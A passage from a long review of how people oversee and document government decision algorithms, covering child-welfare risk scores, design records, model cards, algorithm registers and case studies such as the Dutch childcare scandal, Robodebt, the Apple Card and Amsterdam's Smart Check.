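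Child-welfare workers who use algorithms every day also stress that they need to explain the models to each other and to policymakers, according to *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020). This requires an account of the whole model rather than of one output.

Some staff use an algorithm mainly to learn what to look for. In the interviews at the agency where caseloads were an obstacle, 14 of the 20 participants valued a sex-trafficking detection tool as a training aid. Supervisors opened it during discussions and went through the warning signs with caseworkers. The same participants resented having to report what the tool flagged. They used the tool's inputs as a checklist, which works even if its output is poor.

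Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' recorded discussions, which can show what staff do with a score when nobody is asking them about it. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. They would therefore probably not have read an explanation of a middling score, even though cases with such scores may be the ones where staff most need help.

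Twelve screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County reviewed design ideas for the county's tool and strongly favoured those that offered more understanding, control and feedback. Feedback may be the most useful of these to an overseer. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the county's screeners did not learn what happened to families after their decisions, so they had little opportunity to improve.

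### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks laws should stop relying on human overseers as the main safeguard. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight all three approaches require. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making their own. He cites laboratory studies and the example of police in London, who judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

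Green also objects that these policies shift blame to the people who use the systems. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who had used it, though the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

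He argues that if an agency trusts a system so little that it expects staff to override it often, the agency should improve the system or stop using it.

He proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. The agency first explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and supplies evidence that people can oversee it. The agency would test the arrangement on laypeople, then on its own staff, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body must approve the plan before the agency can use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already handles surveillance technology in a similar way, with published reports, a public meeting and a council decision. For the benefit score, this would shift attention from whether the officer should have caught a wrong flag to whether the city should have adopted the score.

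The Allegheny results count against the strongest version of Green's argument, and he acknowledges them briefly. Screeners with their own sources of information compensated for many wrong scores under real conditions. But an agency can't assume the same result where staff see only the information the software used, or have only seconds to decide.

The results also do not weaken his point about blame. Even a screener who compensates for every miscalculated score cannot change what the score predicts. The county says on its public page that the tool estimates the likelihood of harm, but the model actually predicts removal from the home. Only the people who designed and approved the tool can answer for the choice of what to predict.

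Allegheny did some of what Green recommends. It commissioned and published an ethical review and two outside evaluations. But Green wants evidence before a tool is launched, and the evaluation of this tool's impact appeared in April 2019, more than two and a half years after launch. Tests before launch, however, would have the same limits as the experiments with planted errors.

### What an override rate leaves out

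Some regulators treat a very low override rate as a warning. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. But a low rate can also mean the system is good. The invented offices below each handle 10,000 yes-or-no cases and override 100 outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 110 | 2,000 |
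| Wrong outputs overridden | 99 | 60 |
| Right outputs overridden | 1 | 40 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Correct override rate | 90% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 12 | 1,980 |

An agency can tell the attentive overseer in Office A from the passive one in Office B only if it knows the correct answers. Setting a target for overrides would not help in Office A and might lead staff to override good decisions.

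Where the answer already exists, as with the misdirected reminder, the agency can find it by having someone fully investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. The sample includes cases where the overseer agreed with the system. Appeals alone are not enough, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

Predictions are harder to check because acting on them may change the outcome. If police protect a woman with a high VioGén rating and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Allegheny's records have a similar problem, because a child can enter foster care after an investigation that would not have happened without a high score.

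A randomised trial can avoid this problem. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers in a Colorado county who decided which reports to investigate. For 17 months, the teams could see risk scores only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children, and statewide hospital records supplied outcomes that did not depend on the agency's own judgement. The designers of the Allegheny tool led the wider research programme.

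Children in families whose score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. This reduction falls just short of statistical significance, but a combined index of harm improved significantly. With the score available, the teams' choices shifted towards children at greater risk of harm, but the teams did not carry out more investigations overall.

The tool did not explain individual scores, but the workers knew that it summarised a family's past records and ignored the new allegation, so they knew when to set a score aside. For example, state law required them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and therefore probably a low score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score also prompted the teams to discuss how a family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better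 than the algorithm would have done alone, although the trial did not test the algorithm alone.

An auditor who counted only how often the teams followed the score would have wrongly concluded that the tool made no difference, because the teams were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score than when they could not.

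## How design choices are recorded, and what the records leave out

The benefits officer can clear one claimant but, like Allegheny's screeners, she cannot change what the score predicts. The city's analysts have already decided what kind of claim the system is meant to detect and how high a score triggers an investigation.

### One claimant, four designs

The analysts trained the score to predict any overpayment, including honest mistakes, but they could have trained it to predict only deliberate fraud. People who move house and then report late are often overpaid because letters go astray, and few of them are dishonest. Suppose that training for fraud cuts the weight on that combination from 0.30 to 0.10 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The claimant's score would then fall to 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.45. The analysts could also have set the threshold at 0.70 instead of 0.50.

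| What the score predicts | Claimant's score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overpayment | 0.65 | Flag | No flag |
| Deliberate fraud | 0.45 | No flag | No flag |

Of the four combinations, only the one the city uses flags him. No explanation of his score would reveal this or show the 0.45, because feature attributions and counterfactuals vary the facts about the claimant and keep the formula fixed. Someone who knows that he scored 0.65 can work out that a threshold of 0.70 would have cleared him, but not whether the city ever considered that threshold.

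The alternatives would also change who else gets flagged. Under the city's design, a shared household never affects whether a claimant is flagged. If the city predicted fraud with a threshold of 0.50, or overpayments with a threshold of 0.70, the system would flag only claimants with all three risk facts, so a shared household could decide the outcome. Predicting fraud with a threshold of 0.70 would flag nobody, so no city would choose it. Of the three workable designs, two would not flag this claimant.

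This doesn't make the city's choice wrong, because the stricter designs would miss many real overpayments. Somebody has to weigh those missed overpayments against the harm of investigating people with valid claims, and a reviewer needs a design record to find out who did so and how.

### What to write down

A useful design record follows the order in which people build a system. The entries below are invented examples for the benefit score. The last column shows what the decision log would record about the same point for this claimant.

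| Design choice | Chosen (and rejected) | Reason, and who decided | Decision log for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pick claims to investigate (phone people with a reminder) | Recover money; head of benefits | – |
| What is predicted | Any overpayment (deliberate fraud) | Too few proven frauds to learn from; lead analyst | – |
| Data and exclusions | Past investigations (a random sample of claims) | Results already known; lead analyst | – |
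| Missing values | No report date counts as late (treat as unknown) | Software default; nobody | Which values were missing |
| Inputs | Late report, move, household (returned post too) | Mailing data are in another system; IT manager | A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 |
| Type of model | Short formula (boosted trees) | Officers can read it; lead analyst | Model version |
| Measure optimised | Share of flags that find an overpayment (money recovered) | Easier to count; lead analyst | Score of 0.65 |
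| Threshold | 0.50 (0.70) | Staff can investigate 300 claims a month; head of benefits | Threshold in force, and the flag |
| Tests by group | Errors by age and district (also for recent movers) | Reports already existed; lead analyst | – |
| Interface | Score and inputs (also a link to mailing records) | Cost; IT manager | Screen and explanation shown |
| Override rules | Reason needed to clear a flag (reason needed either way) | Save time; head of benefits | Officer's action, reason and time taken |
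| Later changes | Yearly retraining (retraining when errors rise) | Fits the budget; head of benefits | Date of decision |

Several of these entries would help the officer. If she knew that the city chose 0.50 to fill 300 investigation slots, she would be less inclined to read a flag as evidence of wrongdoing. She would also learn from the entry on data that the score was trained only on people whom earlier officers had investigated, so it may reflect those officers' suspicion of anyone who moves. The entry "Software default; nobody" is embarrassing, but it identifies a choice that no one has yet examined.

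The log needs to include the model version and the threshold in force so that a reviewer can match the case to the design record and tell which set of choices produced the flag.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system, such as risk assessments and staff manuals, from records that come from it, such as logs of what it did. Software can capture much of a log automatically, but people have to supply the reasons for a threshold or an override, so reasons are the easiest part to leave out.

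### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a wider scheme based on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges who review such a decision generally ask whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the decision was right. A proper process includes considering every relevant fact and no irrelevant or inaccurate ones. Cobbe and colleagues want automated decisions to be "reviewable" in the same way, whether companies or public bodies make them.

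One framework divides the life of a system into four stages. Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, impact assessment and procurement. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences for people, and investigation covers audit and disclosure. In this framework, the people responsible for each stage work out who might later have to answer to whom, and keep records that are relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the likely reader.

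A reviewer can often do this work without understanding how the model produces its score. For the benefit claim, she would look at the list of inputs, the training data and what the system held about the claimant. She would find that the address on the reminder, a plainly relevant fact, was not among the inputs.

Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", where people fail to record something because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need it. The meeting at which a manager picked 0.50 is a likely example. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem, because the important page can be hidden, deliberately or by accident, in a huge or badly organised file. A partial file may mislead readers about where a fault lies.

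Under the scheme, the organisation that runs the system judges which records are relevant and proportionate, and it may have the most to lose from a full account.

### Model cards and datasheets

Developers already use two standard formats, model cards and datasheets. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), a model card documents a model's performance, intended use and limitations, along with basic facts such as its version and who built it. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and possible biases, and any obvious tasks it should not be used for.

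A datasheet for the city's training data would record that the data came from past investigations. A model card would list the error rates and include a warning against using the score for anything but choosing claims to check. Both would help an analyst in another city who was thinking of adopting the score. But these formats mainly describe a finished product, and a model card could be complete without any record that the city had considered predicting fraud. Datasheets and model cards therefore cover only part of a design record, and they contain nothing about individual cases.

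### Proving that the rule stayed the same

Some organisations don't want to publish their decision rule because people might game it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to hold such an organisation to its rule anyway. Their summary, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), calls the aim "procedural regularity", meaning that decisions follow "a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases".

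Before making any decisions, the city would publish a commitment to its rule, such as

commitment = H(rule, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and r is a long random number that the city keeps secret. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the city can't find a different rule that produces the same string. For each claim, the city publishes similar commitments to the inputs and the result, plus a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed result, without seeing any of them. The claimant would also receive the information needed to confirm that the inputs were his own.

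Suppose staff quietly lowered the threshold to 0.30 in one district. A claimant there with a late report and a shared household scores exactly 0.30 and would be flagged, but the city could not produce a valid proof for the flag. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract of a talk on the same kind of protocol, describes the result as an audit log that the public can verify.

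This would not help the man with the misdirected reminder. The city applied its rule to him correctly, so the proof would be valid even though the flag was wrong. The method also can't show that 0.30 is a sensible weight, that the city's records are true, or that the officer looked at the file. *Accountable Algorithms* presents procedural regularity as a basis for further questions, such as whether a system discriminates. That seems right, because an auditor who tests a rule for discrimination needs to know that the city used that rule.

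Later work extends the idea. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating, even when the records and the rules about them are secret. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of research on a method for proving how a developer trained a model. The method keeps the model and the data secret, and it worked for logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model.

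A much simpler use of commitments may be more valuable for supervision. If the city published a hash of each design record entry on the day it wrote the entry, it could later prove that nobody had rewritten the reason for the threshold after a complaint. This needs no zero-knowledge proofs, because the city would eventually show the entry to a reviewer.

### Running the versions nobody chose

With real data, analysts can build the alternatives and see what difference they make. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used American census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 to train models that predicted who had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, including which inputs to exclude, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to set the cutoff. Each decision had two to five options, and they ran all 61,440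 combinations.

They scored each model on how differently it treated racial groups. For each pair of groups, they calculated the gap in the share of insured people the model correctly identified and the gap in the share of uninsured people it wrongly labelled as insured. The score was the largest of all these gaps, so 0 means equal treatment and 1 is the worst possible result.

The fairness scores covered the full range from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19), so a team that picked the most accurate model would have left fairness largely to chance.

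The most influential decision was how to split the data for training and testing, which is an obscure choice. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in scores by itself, and for another 31.3% in combination with the cutoff. The cutoff alone accounted for 8.1%. Whether the model could see race or sex, which a committee would probably debate at length, was not among the ten most influential factors by itself. A design record that covered only the choices people had argued about would have missed the data split.

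However, these figures probably exaggerate how much the models themselves differed. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so one or two predictions can move its rate from 0 to 1, and the score depends on the largest gap between any two groups. That may be why the choice of how to divide the data mattered so much. A perfect score can also be meaningless, since a model that labels everybody the same way gets a perfect 0. Some of the 61,440 versions are also hard to defend, such as those that drop small racial groups from the training data. Simson and colleagues included this practice to show its effects and warned against it.

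Their second experiment is more troubling for anyone who relies on records. They kept each model unchanged and tested it in 28 ways. The tests compared every racial group separately or white people with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used all the test data or only a part, such as Los Angeles or people with US citizenship. For 94.51% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the standard test and a perfect 0 on another.

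An organisation could therefore report an excellent fairness score without changing its model or stating a false number. The entry on tests by group needs to list the groups, the places and the exclusions. It is much more useful if the organisation committed to these before seeing any results, which it could prove by publishing them in advance.

Running the alternatives doesn't have to take much computation. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, their estimates of how much the important decisions mattered were almost identical to those from the full set. The ranking of minor decisions was much less reliable.

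The experiments measured gaps between groups, not how often one person's result changed from version to version. The second measure would be more useful to an overseer. One of three workable designs flags the benefit claimant. If the officer's screen showed this, she would have a reason to look harder at his file than at one that every design flags.

### What model cards contain

Most organisations write down far less than the table above lists. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of model documentation. It covered 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a model card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then checked which sections of the cards the developers had filled in.

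| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly explained how they had built a model and seldom where it fails, which is what an overseer needs to know. Many of these models were hobby projects that will never be used to make decisions about people, so the low averages are less alarming than they look. But even among the most popular models, fewer than half of the model cards had a limitations section.

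*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 more recent cards from the same site. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and the measures used to evaluate it, while only about 20% covered interpretability. The sample is small and the categories are different, so these figures don't show how much documentation has improved, but technical detail is still the best-covered part.

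Both audits checked whether a topic appeared, which does not show that the section is accurate. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that its researchers had difficulty reliably judging whether a card described a model's scope accurately. *Data Cards* (2022) followed more than 18 people who were documenting datasets, and found that they tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset and edit it. This saved time, but it produced identical, inaccurate answers and spread the original card's errors to cards that a keyword audit would have counted as complete.

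### What public registers contain

Governments have set up registers where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The UK's is among the best known, and central government departments must contribute to it. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reported that it had 125 published records in spring 2026. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows these bodies to withhold information that could, for example, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

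*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) points out that nobody verifies register entries and that there is no penalty for leaving one out. It examines a tool that two English police forces planned to use to grade the risk of domestic abuse. The 2022 entry lists the data sources and 46 risk factors, which is more detail than most systems get. In it, the forces also promised an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 they had not added one, and the fact that they had put the tool on hold appeared only in other sources.

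China requires companies to file detailed information, including a security self-assessment, before they offer a public-facing AI service, and to report changes within ten working days. Regulators can demand evidence and block a service that fails to register. The public sees only basic facts such as the name and purpose, whereas anyone can read Britain's register, though no official verifies it. Pi and colleagues could not observe how carefully Chinese officials check the filings.

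Other registers have similar gaps. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) audited two German platforms against a checklist. The federal administration's platform has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. The paper also summarises a Dutch study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, in which only 5% of register entries included an assessment of fundamental rights and more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. According to other research it cites, Amsterdam and Helsinki filled their early registers with uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection. A score like the city's is the kind of system such a register might omit.

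In Australia, most federal departments and agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) found 110 statements, but none for another 30 bodies that the requirement may cover. Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the official standard without adding anything of substance. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that were using AI.

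These audits show only what organisations publish. A department with a thin public entry may keep a thorough internal file, which outsiders can't check. Still, a promised assessment that never appears is a bad sign. Even an overseer who works for the organisation may know no more than the public if only the developers see the internal file.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* page reports that in March 2026 the service evaluated how well the British government's records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is a sensible goal, but trust is a poor measure for supervision, because a well-written record of a bad system should make people trust that system less.

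### Whether records help people notice problems

Very few experiments have tested this. In the most relevant one, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with an unfamiliar facial recognition dataset. Engineers who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those who did not, and relied on it heavily to work out what a problem involved. According to Mishra's lecture slides on the study, 23 engineers took part, and all but one of those who received a datasheet opened it.

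That is a better reception than most explanations get, perhaps because the engineers had to learn about the data before they could start. But the study was small, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher may make people more conscientious. Boyd also measured whether engineers noticed problems, not whether they would have built a system that made fewer wrong decisions.

Liang and colleagues ran a larger test with a weaker outcome. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately relative to 92 similar models. This shows that people respond to documentation, but they may have felt reassured without learning anything about a model's limits. The more useful finding may be that each card took about 40 minutes to write.

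Readers who aren't engineers probably need something different. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) concludes from its studies that model cards, unless carefully designed, are inaccessible to many people who use models in their work. It proposes a card that lets readers try the model on their own data. A benefits officer could use one to learn how the formula behaves, but not why anyone chose it.

None of these studies tested whether overseers catch more errors in a series of automated decisions when they have a design record. The case for using design records to check single decisions therefore rests on what the records could contain. There is somewhat better evidence that they help the people who build systems.

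### Records written by the party under scrutiny

Critics object that design records become a compliance exercise, because the organisation under scrutiny writes them, chooses what to include, and has an incentive to make its decisions look careful. The audits support this objection fairly well, and the strongest evidence is the Australian statements that repeated the official standard.

Record-keeping can also change the work it is supposed to document, which Chappidi and colleagues call "accountability capture". Once an organisation decides what to track, people adjust their behaviour to suit, and some try to get around the tracking. Their survey of 100 professionals found employees who resisted record-keeping, and tension between what organisations wanted for themselves and what outsiders demanded. If the city's log records how long each file stays open, for example, officers may leave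 files open while they do something else. Such logs also put staff under surveillance, and staff may reasonably object.

One way to make reasons harder to invent later is to record them when the decision is made. An analyst who explains a threshold before anyone has complained cannot tailor the reason to the complaint, and a published hash of the record would prove its date. But the analyst can still record an uninformative reason, such as "standard practice".

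Automatic recording leaves people less discretion over what gets recorded. Of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 seem to have got it from the software that built the model. Software could also record model versions, thresholds, missing values and the screen an officer saw. It can't record why the head of benefits preferred a threshold of 0.50, or an alternative that nobody typed in.

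Outside access is the best answer to a self-serving record because it lets outsiders rely less on the record. A regulator or researcher with the city's data and code could train the fraud version, try the 0.70 threshold and count the people who would no longer be flagged, whatever the design record contains. In the German audit, by contrast, the researchers had to mark many items "No Access", including how the platforms check and update their entries. Even with access, an outsider can reconstruct what the alternatives would have done, but not whether the city knew.

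Writing a record may also help before anyone reads it. The Dutch study that found so few rights assessments also found that registration made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Writing the record for the benefit score would have helped when an analyst had to fill in the line on missing values and realised that a claimant with no report date counts as late.

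That only works if people can't leave the line blank. Peljto and colleagues summarise a survey of 34 registers in the EU, which recommends that organisations justify missing information instead of leaving a field empty. "Nobody decided this" is a poor reason for a rule that sends investigators to people's homes, but it lets a manager see what to fix.

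## Inquiries, investigations and lawsuits that depended on records

Courts, regulators and journalists may have to work out years later what a system did to people, often against the wishes of the organisation that ran it. Six cases from benefits, credit and schools show how much they could prove and whether anything changed as a result.

### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax service, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model to score applications for the risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A civil servant had to review high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the reviewer received no information about why the score was high.

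That left the reviewer worse off than the benefits officer in the earlier example, who at least sees the claimant's inputs. The reviewer knew only that software had found something suspicious. A reviewer who knows only that can search the whole file or, more quickly, treat the first small irregularity as the answer.

The tax service wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay thousands of euros. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* explains that parents who asked what mistake they had made got no answer, partly because the civil servants didn't know either.

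The model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones, and it adapted from experience. An explanation that listed nationality among the reasons for a flag would have given reviewers grounds to object, but it is doubtful that many would have. A news article in the AI Incident Database describes an audit that found the tax authorities focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", so some reviewers might have taken nationality as confirmation that the flag was right. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, professionals could see that an AI was marking women down, yet they followed it as readily as the fair one.

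The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, proved the discrimination largely from data the tax service had stored, including data it should have deleted. The service should have removed second nationalities from its database in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In December 2021 the authority fined the tax service €2.75 million for keeping the second nationalities and using them to decide whom to investigate, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

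A parliamentary inquiry found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then parents had spent years trying to correct their own cases. Some had gone to court, where the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the tax service's position. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reported that the data protection authority's chairman later called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness". Parents lost even though the judges could reverse a decision, which is the power that laws on human supervision try to give an overseer.

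Other parts of the government continued the practice after the fault was proven. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination urged the government to halt data-driven profiling for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

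### Robodebt's one-line rule

The calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme could be understood without an explanation method. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency demanded money back.

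An invented example with a simplified benefit shows what went wrong. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100. She is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 each time. Then she finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual income is A$26,000, so her average is A$1,000, and the scheme calculates

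debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

She owes nothing. The calculation is correct only for someone whose income hardly varies, and people who claim benefits for part of a year often have the most variable incomes.

Finding this fault requires only dividing by 26. The agency could have printed the calculation on every letter, and the explanation would have been faithful, but the debt would still have been unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the Royal Commission into the scheme found that averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

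Few people inside the agency could check individual debts. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" at the outset was a key factor in the harm. The coded rules were also rigid and stayed in force until somebody changed them.

People outside the agency did catch errors. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, and several oversight bodies held inquiries while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme nevertheless lasted until 2019. As overrides, the tribunal's decisions were correct, but each one settled only the debt of the person who appealed and left the rule in place for everyone else.

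The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. The government had given it more than 958,000 documents, and it heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's preface. The Commission needed a large archive because direct evidence of what had happened was scarce. It explains that it had to quote emails, briefs and other documents at length to show how it reached its conclusions.

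Those papers showed that officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 staff at the department responsible for social security law advised that averaging did not fit the Act and would require new legislation. Officials left both the averaging and the advice out of the proposal that went to Cabinet in early 2015. In 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that the debts were unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* quotes the Commissioner, who found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal.

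In this case, people had written down the crucial reason against the design. A standard design record with a line for legal basis would have made the 2014 advice harder to lose, but the officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal might well have filled in that line too and left the advice out again. A form can more easily prevent unwitting opacity, where nobody thinks to write something down, than an omission like this one.

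In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2020 it settled a class action, cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and apologised. Lawyers for the claimants later used evidence from the Commission's archive to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

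### Re-running the Apple Card's decisions

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap in his household. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits within days, before anyone had established whether the original limits were wrong.

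The entrepreneur also complained that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. American law didn't require an explanation for a small credit limit. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) points out that lenders have to give reasons only when they deny credit.

The Department regulates banks in New York, and it could demand things no customer could. It reviewed several thousand pages of records and obtained the underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It ran a regression, a standard method for separating the effects of several factors. In simple form, such a test fits an equation like

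limit = a + b × credit score + c × income + d × debt + … + g × woman

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If g is close to zero, women and men with the same finances get about the same limits. The Department found that applicants with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, whatever their sex, and it found no violation of fair lending law.

It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments, and the decisions appeared to match its credit policy. So the reasons had been recoverable, but the agent on the phone had no access to them. Complainants who compared themselves with their spouses typically had different credit scores from them, and in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

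An explanation at the time might have prevented much of the dispute. A wife told that her credit limit was low because the mortgage was in her husband's name would still have had a reason to be angry, but she would have known what to change. She would not have learned whether the bank treated women worse in general, because that required data on everyone else.

The regression cannot detect some disparities because it compares her with a man who also has no mortgage and a single credit card. If women are more often left off the mortgage, the equation treats the effect as a difference in credit history, and g stays near zero. The Department acknowledges the wider problem that even lawful scoring can perpetuate inequality. Its report does not include the regression results, so outsiders have to trust the regulator, much as customers had to trust the bank.

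The companies made some improvements. Goldman Sachs dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before they could challenge their credit limit, and the card's website now describes the data used in credit decisions. In June 2020 the companies started a programme that tells some rejected applicants, step by step, how to qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card.

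### Amsterdam stops its own system

Amsterdam built its welfare screening model, Smart Check, with the childcare scandal in recent memory. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. It used 15 data points to label an application for assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city described this in a public register entry. That was an improvement on its early register, which had left out fraud detection.

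The entry also described a planned pilot from April to July 2023, after which the city would decide whether the new method was better for its residents. Recording this beforehand mattered because a department that describes a system as a trial can abandon it without admitting failure.

Tests before the pilot had shown bias, and the city revised the model. Some biases remained when the pilot ran on live applications, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The bias seems to have changed direction. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary and not a strong source, describes early versions that wrongly targeted migrants and men, and a later version that targeted Dutch nationals and women. The builders had tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, counting some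 past cases more heavily than others. This kind of correction is tuned to past applicants and can overshoot when different people apply.

The city found both kinds of bias by comparing results across groups, which required it to keep the labels, the outcomes of the checks and the applicants' characteristics together. The explanation of a single case would not have shown either one. The inputs were supposed to be non-sensitive, so the model would have had no curve for sex or nationality to inspect.

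Outsiders could later check the city's account because the city responded to a public records request by disclosing several versions of the model and data on how they had evaluated real applicants. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw analysed them, and a copy of their article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site calls the access "unprecedented". They could compare the versions because the city had kept the ones it rejected, which most organisations would not have done.

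Smart Check is good evidence that records and testing can stop a system. It is weaker evidence for interpretable models, since an opaque model put through the same pilot and group comparisons would probably have been stopped too. It also provides little evidence about whether the employees who checked the labels caught wrong ones, because the city did not rely on them to settle the question.

### Houston's unverifiable teacher scores

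Between 2011 and 2016, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by comparing their students' improvement on tests with a statistical model's prediction. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how the company calculated a score or verify that it was right. The district had announced a goal of removing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News.

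The teachers received summary reports and lists of the students linked to them, according to Midpage's case summary, *Houston Federation of Teachers*. A teacher could therefore notice that a student on the list had never been in her class, but she couldn't recalculate the score.

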